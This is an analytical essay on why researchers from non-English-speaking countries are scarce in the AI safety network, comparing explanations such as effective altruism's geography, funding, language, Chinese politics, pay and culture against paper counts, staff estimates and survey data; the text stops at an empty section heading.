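# Why AI safety networks contain few researchers from non-English-speaking countries: the competing explanations and the evidence

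## The question and the explanations offered for it

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause, but the field's scope is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce such harms. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that are hard to reconcile with this view. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for work on severe risks from advanced AI, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

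The term "AI safety" covers two groups of researchers, those who write the literature and those who belong to the network. The literature includes all published papers on AI safety in the broad sense, including work on robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual conditions), fairness and explainability. The network consists of the organisations, fellowships, funders, events and forums whose members work on severe risks from advanced AI and know one another's work. A professor in Seoul who studies bias in lending models contributes to the literature but may never have met anyone in the network.

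Researchers from non-English-speaking countries seem scarce in the AI safety network. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder also funds much of the field, describes a community clustered in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The network's hubs are cities like these, where safety employers, funders and events are concentrated. The scarcity matters to people outside the hubs. *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, an essay by a developer of language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English, warns that AI systems may fail African populations unnoticed because no African researcher is present to point it out.

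### How the network began and how people join it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and Transformer traces modern alignment research, which tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, to his work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, reports that the institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006 and invited Yudkowsky to speak at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The blog grew into LessWrong, a forum that opened in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's posts as its first content. Also in Oxford, Toby Ord and William MacAskill drew together the ideas behind effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort and now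 ranks AI risk among its main causes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016.

In those years a person could follow nearly all of this from anywhere, given good English and an internet connection. That changed somewhat around 2013 for readers in places like Prague or Taipei, who could not attend meetings in the Bay Area. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, many core members stopped posting around then, partly because the in-person community there was growing.

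Newcomers now have something closer to a pipeline into the field. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It credits much of the growth to field-building, meaning courses, groups, fellowships and events that bring new people in. BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation, runs introductory courses that have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time safety roles. Either BlueDot trained most of the field or, more likely, the two counts define the field differently. After a course, a newcomer might join a university group, post on a forum and apply to a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. A grant or a job may follow. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic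 funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. The survey covered only people who had entered the field, so it cannot show who else would have joined if there had been a project near them.

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, illustrate the path into AI safety with an imagined student. She studies computer science at an American research university, joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on safety papers. A student in Osaka could still use the forums but might have no such club to join.

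### Who counts as non-Anglophone

"Non-Anglophone" can refer to where a person lives, where they come from or which language they learned first. Lin, a hypothetical researcher, grew up in Chengdu speaking Mandarin, took a doctorate in Edinburgh and now works for a safety organisation in London. She counts as British by residence and Chinese by origin. Counting by first language groups her with Mandarin speakers from Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, some of whom have never lived in China. If she moved to Beijing, only her classification by residence would change.

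Migration of this kind is common enough to matter. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, which covers the effective altruism community, found that 12.4% of respondents living in the United States had come from another country, as had 34.1% of those in the United Kingdom and 62% of those in Switzerland. The newcomers to Switzerland were mostly German, then French, so most had moved between non-Anglophone countries.

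The choice of measure also matters for the explanations. A language barrier would still affect Lin after she moved from Chengdu to London. Pressure from the Chinese state would weaken, though perhaps not disappear if her family stayed behind, and a shortage of paid positions in Chengdu would no longer affect her. A count by residence alone would hide the language barrier and, if the cause was state pressure or a lack of jobs, exaggerate the shortage of Chinese talent.

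### Six explanations

One explanation is that people enter AI safety through effective altruism (EA), which is concentrated in certain countries. Transformer reports that the movement dominates the AI safety ecosystem. On this account, people who join a local EA group because of global poverty hear about AI risk from members they trust, some take a course, and a few reach a fellowship whose selectors share their vocabulary. Able researchers in cities without a group never hear the argument in person, so they never apply. The movement's geography is consistent with this. Of respondents to the 2024 survey, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 7.0% in Germany and 5.8% in the Netherlands, while few or none lived in South East Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Elsey and Moss caution that energetic local organisers can inflate a city's share by urging members to respond.

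Another explanation is funding. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, and American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so private donors largely determine what work gets done. Donors and employers find it easiest to assess people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, said that "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". Grants then go to the hubs and pay for salaries and offices there, and a researcher in Jakarta who wants to do the same work has to emigrate or do something else. If this is right, other countries have plenty of interested, talented people and lack only the paid positions.

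Language could put non-native speakers at a disadvantage at several points. Elsey and Moss note that most EA material is in English, and suggest that its early readers therefore naturally came from English-speaking countries. Early readers become senior members, who choose the next intake. Entry to the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, depends on winning the trust of existing members, for instance by posting strong work on LessWrong, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. Somebody who writes English slowly needs more time for each post. Speech may be a greater disadvantage still. *English as a dominant language in the movement*, an essay for activists, argues that listeners tend to judge people with foreign accents as less competent and less trustworthy, and that this disadvantages organisations run by non-native speakers when funders assess them.

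The political explanation covers only China, but China has so many AI researchers that it could account for a large part of the gap. Universities and companies there answer to the state, so researchers might risk their careers by warning in public that humans may lose control of AI, or by taking foreign money to study the question. According to this explanation, they keep quiet or stay with approved topics, and foreigners find nobody to invite. International rivalry would make this worse, since an American call to slow down can look like an attempt to hold China back.

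Industry incentives are another explanation. Capability work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, can pay millions of dollars a year, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI safety cannot match such sums. Graduates go where pay and status are high, and their friends follow them. This explanation has to depend on how the rewards for capability and safety work compare in each place, because capability salaries are highest in the Bay Area, which also has one of the densest populations of safety researchers. In California, safety researchers can find well-paid posts, some of them inside the AI companies, while elsewhere the companies that hire for capability work face no competition from safety employers.

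Finally, culture might affect whether the message sounds sensible at all. Where popular stories cast robots as helpers, as many writers say of Japan, a warning about extinction may seem foreign and melodramatic. *AI Safety in China* (Lao Mein, 2023), a LessWrong post, called effective altruism a toxic brand in China because of the idea of altruism itself, and a reader suggested that many Chinese families remember being duped by people who claimed moral superiority. On this view, even a perfect translation would change little, because the ideas themselves are the obstacle.

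The table shows what to expect if each explanation is right. "Many" and "few" are relative to the base rate, which is a country's share of all AI researchers or AI papers.

| Explanation | Where members should be many | Where members should be few | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA's footprint | The Netherlands, Germany, Estonia | India, China, Japan | Many members where the movement is small |
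| Grants | Any country where funders pay salaries, whatever its language | Countries without paid safety posts | Membership that holds steady after the money shrinks |
| Language | India, the Netherlands | China, Japan | Few members in India |
| Politics in China | Among Chinese researchers abroad | China alone | Open discussion of severe AI risk by researchers in China |
| Industry incentives | Places where safety work matches capability work in pay and prestige | Places where only capability employers recruit | Researchers who turn down safety posts with equal pay and prestige |
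| Culture | Countries where fear of AI is already common | Japan, and perhaps among Japanese researchers abroad | Japanese researchers as worried about AI as their peers elsewhere |

### Why one country cannot settle the matter

The Netherlands has a large EA community for its size and, as Elsey and Moss mention, some of the best English in the world. If the network turns out to include many Dutch researchers, that would fit both the language explanation and the EA explanation. Because the two possible causes occur together, a problem known as confounding, nobody can tell from this case alone which of them is at work.

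China is an even harder case, because every proposed cause may be present there at once. Lao Mein wrote that AI safety was almost nonexistent in the country and blamed a mixture of brand, pay and low status. A commenter replied that the absence was "due almost entirely to the language barrier". More evidence that the field is absent from China would not show which of them was right. Nigeria does not isolate the effect of language either. English is its official language and its researchers are reportedly missing too, but African respondents are also nearly absent from the EA survey, so the movement's small presence there could also explain the gap.

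An explanation can also have cause and effect reversed. Countries with more safety grants probably have more safety researchers, but funders also go where researchers already are. The Future of Humanity Institute was funded mainly by the Oxford Martin School in its first decade. By Sandberg's account its funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy made its two major grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, when the institute had been studying AI risk for years. Researchers attracted money, which then let the institute expand to around 40 staff. But much of the 2018 grant went unspent because the university's philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire and then froze hiring altogether. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

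Comparing two countries that are alike in most respects but differ in one gives better evidence than studying either alone. Graduates in India and the Netherlands both use English widely, so if language were the main barrier, EA should be strong in both countries. It is far stronger among the Dutch, and Brazil, India, China and the Philippines together supply only about 3.5% of the survey's respondents. China and Japan differ sharply in their politics, but both have small EA communities and languages equally remote from English. Real pairs differ in more than one respect (India is also much poorer than the Netherlands and much further from London), so a comparison can weaken an explanation but not rule it out. Comparisons over time help with reverse causation, because a cause has to come before its effect.

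These considerations suggest which cases are worth studying. Germany, the Netherlands and Estonia have active EA communities and a main language other than English, so they are the natural places to look for the movement's influence, though their researchers also tend to speak English well. India has a very large pool of engineers who studied in English, and little EA. Grants are a separate case because safety funding shrank abruptly in one period, which allows a before-and-after comparison. China needs two cases, one on whether researchers there can discuss severe AI risk in public, and one on how safety work compares with capability work in pay and prestige. Japan is rich and democratic and has strong universities, which rules out politics like China's as an explanation and leaves language, EA's small presence and culture to be distinguished. MATS selects people from many countries through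 one process and brings them to Berkeley and London, so its fellows, like Lin, can be local residents who come from other countries.

All of these comparisons depend on a reliable measure of the gap. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counts papers by country and topic in its ETO Research Almanac. Staff are harder to count, and are usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work that adds up to it.

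## How large the gap is: papers and network members counted separately

The ETO Research Almanac has the broadest count of AI safety papers by country. Its current edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO credits a paper to a country when at least one author works for an organisation there, so the figures measure where researchers work, not their origin or first language.

| Country | Share of all safety papers | Safety papers | Citations per paper | Growth, 2019–2024 |
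|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 11,829 | 48.1 | 66% |
| China | 12% | 6,772 | 35.5 | 365% |
| Germany | 5% | 2,588 | 32.3 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 2,471 | 37.8 | 119% |
| India | 4% | 2,327 | 13.0 | 1,481% |
| Canada | 3% | 1,486 | 39.8 | 137% |
| Australia | 2% | 1,186 | 50.9 | 177% |
| France | 2% | 1,159 | 32.0 | 109% |
| Italy | 2% | 1,047 | 25.5 | 176% |
| Japan | 2% | 931 | 26.9 | 130% |

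These shares imply a world total of about 56,000 papers. Researchers in the United States wrote the most. China's output is more than half of America's and is growing much faster, and Germany produced slightly more than the United Kingdom. India's growth rate looks very high because it started from so few papers. If the growth figure compares 2024 with 2019, India produced at most about 140 safety papers in 2019.

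ETO also ranks countries by highly cited papers alone, meaning the 10% of each year's papers with the most citations. The United States has 1,643 of these (30%), China 916 (16%), the United Kingdom 313 (6%) and Germany 264 (5%). Australia, Canada and Singapore follow, then India and Italy with 100 each and South Korea with 99. France and Japan drop out of the top ten. About 14% of both American and Chinese safety papers are highly cited, compared with 10% of German and 4% of Indian papers. Weak papers are therefore a poor explanation for any shortage of Chinese members in the network. Tsinghua University in Beijing produced the most highly cited safety papers of any organisation (145), followed by Carnegie Mellon University (126).

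### What ETO classes as AI safety

ETO counts a paper as AI safety research if its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, once people are using them. It calls this definition "broad by design", and the topics that normally qualify include robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and the testing of deployed systems. Staff at ETO's parent centre labelled a sample of papers by hand. ETO then chose simple rules, mostly keywords, that were right at least 74% of the time on test papers, used them to roughly label a much larger set, and trained a classifier on the result. The rules could use publication year, so some of the growth in the table may come from the classifier being more likely to label recent papers as AI safety research. Any such bias should affect all countries about equally.

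ETO's definition normally excludes some work that matters to the network, including research agendas and arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. ETO says public policy papers are also less likely to qualify, even when they discuss AI safety. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count. The Almanac therefore leaves out much of what the network's governance researchers write, though it includes thousands of papers by people who have never thought about existential risk.

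ETO also excludes papers with neither an English title nor an English abstract. According to ETO's *Documentation*, Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, and readers should interpret the figures for China with particular care. The Chinese total is surely too low, though nobody can say by how much. A comparison of safety papers with all AI papers is less affected, because the same filter applies to both. It would mislead only if Chinese authors published a different share of their safety work in Chinese than of their other AI work.

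The American share is also less reliable than it looks, and the figures from the three editions should not be read as a trend. The share was 40% in the first edition, which ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* summarised for 2017 to 2022, and 30% a year later in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023. It is now 21%, while China's share was 12% every time. Applied to ETO's totals, these percentages give about 12,000 American papers in the first edition, 13,500 in the second and 11,829 in the third. The latest edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American output was much higher, so the American count should have risen. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which is the likelier reason for the fall.

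### One paper, three countries

Suppose Lin, the imagined researcher from Chengdu who works in London, writes a paper on why a car's camera system fails in fog, with one colleague in Munich and two in Beijing. ETO's classifier would probably accept the paper, because robustness is within ETO's definition. ETO would then credit the United Kingdom, Germany and China with one paper each. The second colleague in Beijing and Lin's Chinese origin would not change the count. If the four had published in a Chinese journal with no English title or abstract, ETO would not have counted the paper. If Lin later argued in a policy journal that governments should license the largest AI models, that paper might not count either, although it would interest network members far more than the one about fog.

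The four English-speaking countries in the top ten (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia) add up to 16,972 papers. China, Germany, France, Italy and Japan add up to 12,497, more than half of them from China. India, where English is an official language but few people speak it as a first language, has 2,327 and is best counted separately. These sums count some papers more than once, because a paper with authors in several countries is counted for each country.

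Between 11,829 and 16,972 different papers have an author in at least one of the four English-speaking countries. The lower figure is right if every British, Canadian and Australian paper also had an American author, and the higher if no paper had authors in more than one of the four countries. For the other five countries, the range is 6,772 to 12,497. The English-speaking group is therefore almost certainly ahead within the top ten, though by an unknown margin. Most countries outside the top ten are not English-speaking, so counting them would narrow the lead.

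The overlap between countries' totals is probably large. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the share of co-author pairs on AI papers who worked in different countries peaked at 36% in 2015–2019. The totals of English-speaking countries may overlap with one another more than those of other countries do. In research on AI bias, 29 of the 79 papers with a British author also had an American one. If the same proportion held for safety research, about 900 of Britain's 2,471 papers would also be in the American total.

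### Papers measured against each country's AI research

China's 12% share of safety papers could still be low, given how much AI research the country produces. To check this, the next table compares the safety counts with ETO's count of all AI papers for the same years. The last column gives safety papers as a share of all AI papers.

| Country | All AI papers | Share of AI papers | Share of safety papers | Safety papers per 100 AI papers |
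|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 14% | 21% | 4.5 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 4% | 5% | 3.9 |
| Canada | 44,181 | 2% | 3% | 3.4 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 4% | 4% | 3.2 |
| France | 40,424 | 2% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Italy | 42,216 | 2% | 2% | 2.5 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 3% | 2% | 1.6 |
| China | 459,932 | 25% | 12% | 1.5 |
| India | 186,797 | 10% | 4% | 1.2 |

The world average is about 3 safety papers per 100 AI papers. Germany is well above it and ahead of the United Kingdom, while France is close to average. China, Japan and India are at about half the average or less. South Korea ranks too low for ETO's safety list, so its rate must be below 2 per 100. The main divide in published papers is between Western and Asian countries. Speaking English makes little visible difference, since India has the lowest rate in the table and Germany the second highest.

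China's shortfall is about as large among highly cited papers. China has 33% of the most cited AI papers but 16% of the most cited safety papers, while the United States has 24% and 30%. A separate count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, also puts China ahead in AI, with 36.5% of highly cited machine-learning papers from 2019 to 2023, compared with 15.4% for the United States and 5.4% for India (ASPI, 2025).

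The shortfall was probably larger in 2019 than it is now. Chinese safety output grew by 365% over the period and Chinese AI output by 119%, so safety's share of the country's AI research roughly doubled. By the same calculation, safety's share doubled in Japan, rose fivefold in India and rose by about a quarter in the United States. Six-year totals don't show this change, and a count of 2026 papers alone might show a much smaller gap between Asia and the West.

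### Counting the network

Papers are a poor guide to who belongs to the network, so the alternative is to count staff. The best-known attempt is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in September 2025. It estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, up from 400 in 2022, with about 600 in technical safety research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. No follow-up seems to have appeared.

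The compiler searched for organisations with Google and the AI research tool Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites. A member of the MATS fellowship's staff also shared data. To estimate headcounts, the compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess", as the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* discussion puts it. The list is therefore probably most complete for organisations already well known in Berkeley and London, and least complete for groups whose websites are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

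Readers pointed out errors in both directions:

- A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said that the list lacked many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. He put his own centre at about 18 technical FTEs, where the list had 10.
- The same reader objected that the post really counts people at AI safety organisations. Academics who work on safety elsewhere, without the label, do not appear.
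- A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on risks from advanced AI.
- Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%.

The missing Chinese groups lower China's share of the count as well as the total. They therefore matter more to the question of who belongs to the network than an undercount spread evenly across countries, which would not change any country's share.

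The table below assigns each active organisation's FTEs to the country of its main office. The post does not give locations, but the home country of most organisations is public knowledge. Sixteen remote, international or very small teams are hard to place, so they share a separate row. The largest, Apart Research, runs online research events and has 30 FTEs.

| Main office | Technical FTEs | Other FTEs | Total | Share |
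|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 362 | 180 | 542 | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 143 | 146 | 289 | 26% |
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| Continental Europe | 13 | 99 | 112 | 10% |
| China | 10 | 35 | 45 | 4% |
| Unclear or spread across countries | 66 | 29 | 95 | 9% |
| All | 604 | 489 | 1,093 | 100% |

The English-speaking countries have at least 77% of the staff. No organisation on the list has a clear main office in India or Japan. Continental Europe has 112 staff, but 50 of them are officials at the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law, leaving 62 others. Germany ranks third among countries in both ETO's safety count and the EA survey, but no organisation on the list can be placed there with confidence.

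The table shows where the network's institutions have their main offices, which is only a rough guide to where their staff live and doesn't show where they grew up. For example, every fellow whom a programme brings to London from abroad would count as British.

The only Chinese entry on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. Adding ten more groups of that size would raise China's share of the network from 4% to 12%, the same as its share of safety papers, and it is believable that the list is missing that many. Raising China's share to 25%, its share of all AI papers, would take about thirty such groups. It is harder to believe that the list is missing thirty, though Chinese universities are large and nobody has done the count.

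Network membership is also hard to define. A group in Shanghai may be outside the network precisely because nobody in Berkeley has heard of it. When another reader named organisations missing from the list, the compiler replied that none of them had come up in the search. Some of the gaps may therefore correctly reflect who is unknown to whom, while others may be mistakes. For example, the list has no group at Tsinghua, which leads the world in highly cited safety papers by ETO's definition, or at the Technical University of Munich, which published 340 safety papers in six years.

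### Using co-authorship to find the network

Looking at who writes papers with whom is a less subjective way to find a community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used this method to study whether safety researchers work with those who study AI ethics, meaning fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. They labelled each author by the share of safety terms among the keywords in that author's papers, linked co-authors, and measured homophily, the proportion of links that join people with the same label.

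Homophily was 83.1%, well above the level with randomly shuffled labels. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, against 21.5% with random labels. Few people connected the two groups, and the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between them.

The definition behind ETO's count covers both groups, so a country could publish many papers on fairness and explainability, score well in the Almanac and have hardly anyone who has worked with a safety researcher in the narrower sense. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, and 1,233 of these had at least two papers. The FTE estimate, by comparison, is about 600 technical staff. Even allowing for the broad keywords, most people who publish on safety at major conferences do not work for one of the listed organisations.

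Roytburg and Miller did not record countries, but someone could apply their method with authors labelled by country to see whether researchers in Seoul or Munich connect to those in Berkeley at all. The method would miss many newcomers in countries with few safety researchers because it drops everyone with a single paper, which removed 78% of the authors in the original study. It would also miss forum posts, meetings and grant decisions, through which much of the network's contact takes place, because it uses only conference papers.

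Data on co-authorship between countries are easier to find for AI as a whole, and they don't support the idea that Chinese researchers are cut off from foreign colleagues. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) tracked joint papers and citations between countries year by year across nearly two million AI papers. In the 1990s, China had far fewer international collaborations than the United States or the European Union. It now rivals both and may soon overtake them. If Chinese researchers are missing from the safety network, the cause must be narrower than a general lack of contact.

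### A field without effective altruism behind it

AI bias research is a useful comparison because it also studies harms from AI but has different origins. Roytburg and Miller describe EA as a heavy influence on AI safety, but trace AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of technology and applied ethics. If EA were the main reason AI safety is concentrated in a few countries, bias research should be more evenly spread.

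*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on AI bias, almost all published from 2015 onward. Authors in the United States contributed to 389 of them. The first author was in the United States for 48.7% of the papers, China for 7%, the United Kingdom for 7%, Germany for 6% and India for 3%. Across the 52 countries with any first-authored paper, the Gini coefficient was 0.78, where 0 means every country contributes equally and 1 means one country contributes everything. Concentration was greatest in general work on fairness, which supplies the definitions and benchmarks that the rest of the field uses. The United States had 55% of the papers in that area, and China had 1.5%.

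Shrestha and colleagues caution that they searched English-language databases, so part of the imbalance comes from their sources. They expect broader coverage to reduce the imbalance but not reverse it. The 692 papers are also a selected set, so the American share of them is not comparable with the 21% in ETO's much larger automatic count. The list of safety organisations is a fairer comparison because it was also assembled by hand, largely from sources in English. The United States accounts for about half of the papers and about half of the organisations.

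American predominance arises in a neighbouring field without much help from EA, so the movement is not needed to explain it in AI safety. The safety network differs more in its British share, which is 26% of staff, against 7% of first-authored bias papers. A good part of that share comes from two employers, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with 75 of the FTEs, and Google DeepMind, with 40. Without them, the United Kingdom still has 18%. The early institutions in Oxford and the EA community around them are an obvious possible explanation for the rest, though a list compiled by someone outside the English-speaking world might give a lower figure.

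The most frequent partnership in bias research is between the United States and the United Kingdom, with 29 joint papers, followed by the United States with Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13). Chinese authors in this field wrote with Americans about as often as German authors did, on 22% and 23% of their papers respectively. India has 25 papers in all, and Shrestha and colleagues single it out as poorly connected for a country with so many engineers.

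### Where papers are scarce and where members are

Nine countries are in ETO's top ten for both AI papers and safety papers. Researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada wrote 31% of the AI papers from those nine countries and 52% of the safety papers, with co-authored papers counted more than once. Those three countries have 77% of the network's staff. Researchers in non-Anglophone countries are therefore somewhat scarce in the safety literature and much scarcer in the network, but the pattern varies by country.

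In Germany, network members are scarce but safety papers are not. German researchers write safety papers at a higher rate than British ones, but hardly any of the network's institutions are in Germany. France is similar, with an average rate of safety papers and two small organisations on the network's list. In India and Japan, papers and members are both scarce. China produces the second-most safety papers in the world, but only half as many as its amount of AI research would predict. Its number of network members is too uncertain to rank.

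Groups, grants and hubs could explain why the network has few members in Germany, since they determine who hears of it and who can earn a living in it. They are a much less convincing explanation for the low rate of safety papers in India and Japan, because an engineer in Bangalore or Osaka can study whether a vision system fails in fog without meeting an effective altruist or applying to an American foundation.

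## Germany, the Netherlands and Estonia: effective altruism outside the English-speaking world

Germany has had one of the five largest EA communities since 2015, yet it has hardly any of the AI safety network's institutions. This is some evidence against the view that people enter AI safety through EA. The Netherlands and Estonia have more EA members per head than Germany, so they are better places to test whether a strong local movement leads to safety work in countries where English is not the main language.

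### From an introductory course to a safety job

The Dutch have documented the path best. Herbert and mariekedev (2026), in *EA Netherlands*, describe a national organisation with two staff, about 750 active members and 16 local groups. Their account comes from a grant renewal application, which gives them a reason to emphasise successes, but they also list failures.

The path usually starts with an introductory course on EA, a reading group with a syllabus in which AI is one topic among several. In 2025, 87 people finished the national organisation's course, up from 36 the year before, and about 250 finished an introductory course somewhere in the country. Members who find the argument about AI risk convincing can then take a specialised course such as AI Safety Fundamentals, which student groups run at several Dutch universities. They meet people already in the field at conferences, retreats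 and a shared office in Amsterdam. They then need a fellowship or an internship to get research experience, and after that a job.

One computer science graduate volunteered with a local AI safety group that EA Netherlands had helped to set up. At the national AI safety retreat she heard a former member of the Dutch EA community describe her own career in European AI policy. She then won a place on a competitive policy fellowship and went on to a research post at a European policy organisation. A mathematics graduate completed training programmes in AI safety, found an internship through a WhatsApp group connected to the EA community, worked on a widely used framework for evaluating language models, and then got a full-time research job. He has said that he would probably not have changed fields without the community and its office, because the Netherlands had few junior safety posts. Both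 graduates found their opening through a person or a chat group that somebody in a city without an EA community would not have known.

Herbert and mariekedev chose these stories to show a range of careers and do not claim that they are typical. Better evidence comes from a study that EA Netherlands commissioned from Bath Social & Development Research. Interviewers spoke to 24 people who had engaged with EA Netherlands over the previous three or four years. The interviewers did not know what they were evaluating and did not prompt anyone about EA Netherlands. Eighteen of the 24 linked it to a concrete change in their career or education, and many of these changes were towards AI safety. Because all 24 had already encountered EA, the study cannot show how many people enter the field without it.

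Many people complete the specialised course but go no further. HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, counted 162 people who had completed AI Safety Fundamentals with groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Tilburg and Utrecht. The groups said the obstacles they faced included having nothing to offer people after the course, a lack of safety jobs in the Netherlands and abroad, and too few academics willing to supervise projects. The forum planned working groups on these problems, but after two meetings it became clear that the members, many of them volunteers, did not have the time.

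### Where EA members live

The EA Survey is the main source on where the movement's members live. It had 2,078 respondents in 2024, down from 3,567 in 2022. Some of the fall may reflect a real decline. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with the programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups worldwide, fell moderately for two years before growing by 20–25% in 2025.

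The survey's respondents choose to take part, so they are not a random sample. The survey team says it cannot tell how representative they are, because nobody knows the true composition of the movement, and it suspects that less engaged members are under-represented. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* compares respondents by the link that brought them to the survey. This comparison can show whether one channel distorts a result, but it provides no information about members who never saw a link.

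To help gauge how much self-selection matters, the table sets the survey beside two measures that do not depend on people answering it. The first is attendance at an EA conference in London, which a reader of *Number of EAs per capita by country*, a post on the EA Forum, compiled by country. The second is the number of people who in 2025 took a full or trial pledge with Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to effective charities. Herbert and mariekedev give the pledge rates. The respondent numbers and most of the other rates are calculated from published shares, totals and approximate populations. All figures are by country of residence except the pledges, which are by the country where people signed up.

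| Country | Share of 2024 respondents | Respondents (approx.) | Respondents per million people | London attendees per million | Pledges per million, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 715 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 280 | 4.1 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 145 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 120 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Estonia | 1.9% | 39 | 29 | – | – |

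Per head, the Netherlands has about four times as many survey respondents as Germany, and three times as many conference visitors and pledges. Keen organisers can raise all three numbers, but reminding members to answer a survey would raise only the first. The Dutch lead therefore looks real. This also means that Germany's third place in the survey owes a lot to its population, and that the movement has fewer members per head there than the 7.0% suggests.

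Estonia's rate is seven times the British one, but it rests on about 39 people. The survey team's caution about energetic organisers matters most in small countries such as Estonia, where organisers can get nearly every member of a group to respond. In the comments under the forum post, an Estonian organiser put the result down to luck, a few active organisers early on and, half-jokingly, getting members to fill out the survey. The survey team also said that many small countries rank in the top ten per head one year and have no respondents in another.

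About a third of the respondents in the Dutch figure came from another country, compared with almost none in Poland. The survey results don't show how many of them grew up speaking English, so the Dutch community is a weaker example of non-Anglophone recruitment than its size suggests. People also leave the Netherlands, and the table counts them in the countries where they now live.

EA was much more Anglophone when it began. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, between 85% and 91% of respondents who had joined in the earliest years lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Among those who had joined in 2017 or later, at least half lived elsewhere. Some early members may have moved to the US or UK after joining, which could explain part of the contrast. By 2024, 32% of all respondents lived in the rest of Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. The shift away from the US and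 UK seems to have slowed or stopped since 2022.

Effective altruism has spread well beyond English speakers, but mostly to rich countries in northern and western Europe. All lower- and middle-income countries supplied about 7% of respondents in 2024, roughly as many as Germany alone. That 7% includes China and India, even though both are among the largest producers of AI papers. The EA explanation fits their near absence from the network quite well, though in China the movement's poor reputation may also keep numbers down.

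This explanation fits Europe much less well. In the 2024 survey, 28% of respondents in Europe outside the United Kingdom described themselves as highly engaged, compared with 41% in the United Kingdom and 24% in the United States. Multiplying these rates by each region's share of respondents shows that highly engaged people in the rest of Europe made up 9% of the whole sample, compared with 8% for the United States and 6% for the United Kingdom. The rest of Europe may have more of the movement's most committed members than either English-speaking country. Yet its share of the network's listed staff is far below theirs, at 6% excluding officials of the European AI Office.

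Highly engaged members may work on poverty or animal welfare, and the staff list probably misses some European groups. But respondents in Europe rated AI risk higher than those in the United States, so lack of interest does not explain Europe's small share of safety staff. Even if the list missed half of Europe's safety staff outside the AI Office, the region would still have well under a fifth of the total. People who join EA in Rotterdam or Leipzig seem to get safety posts much less often than those who join in London, unless they move.

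### Which safety organisations grew out of EA groups

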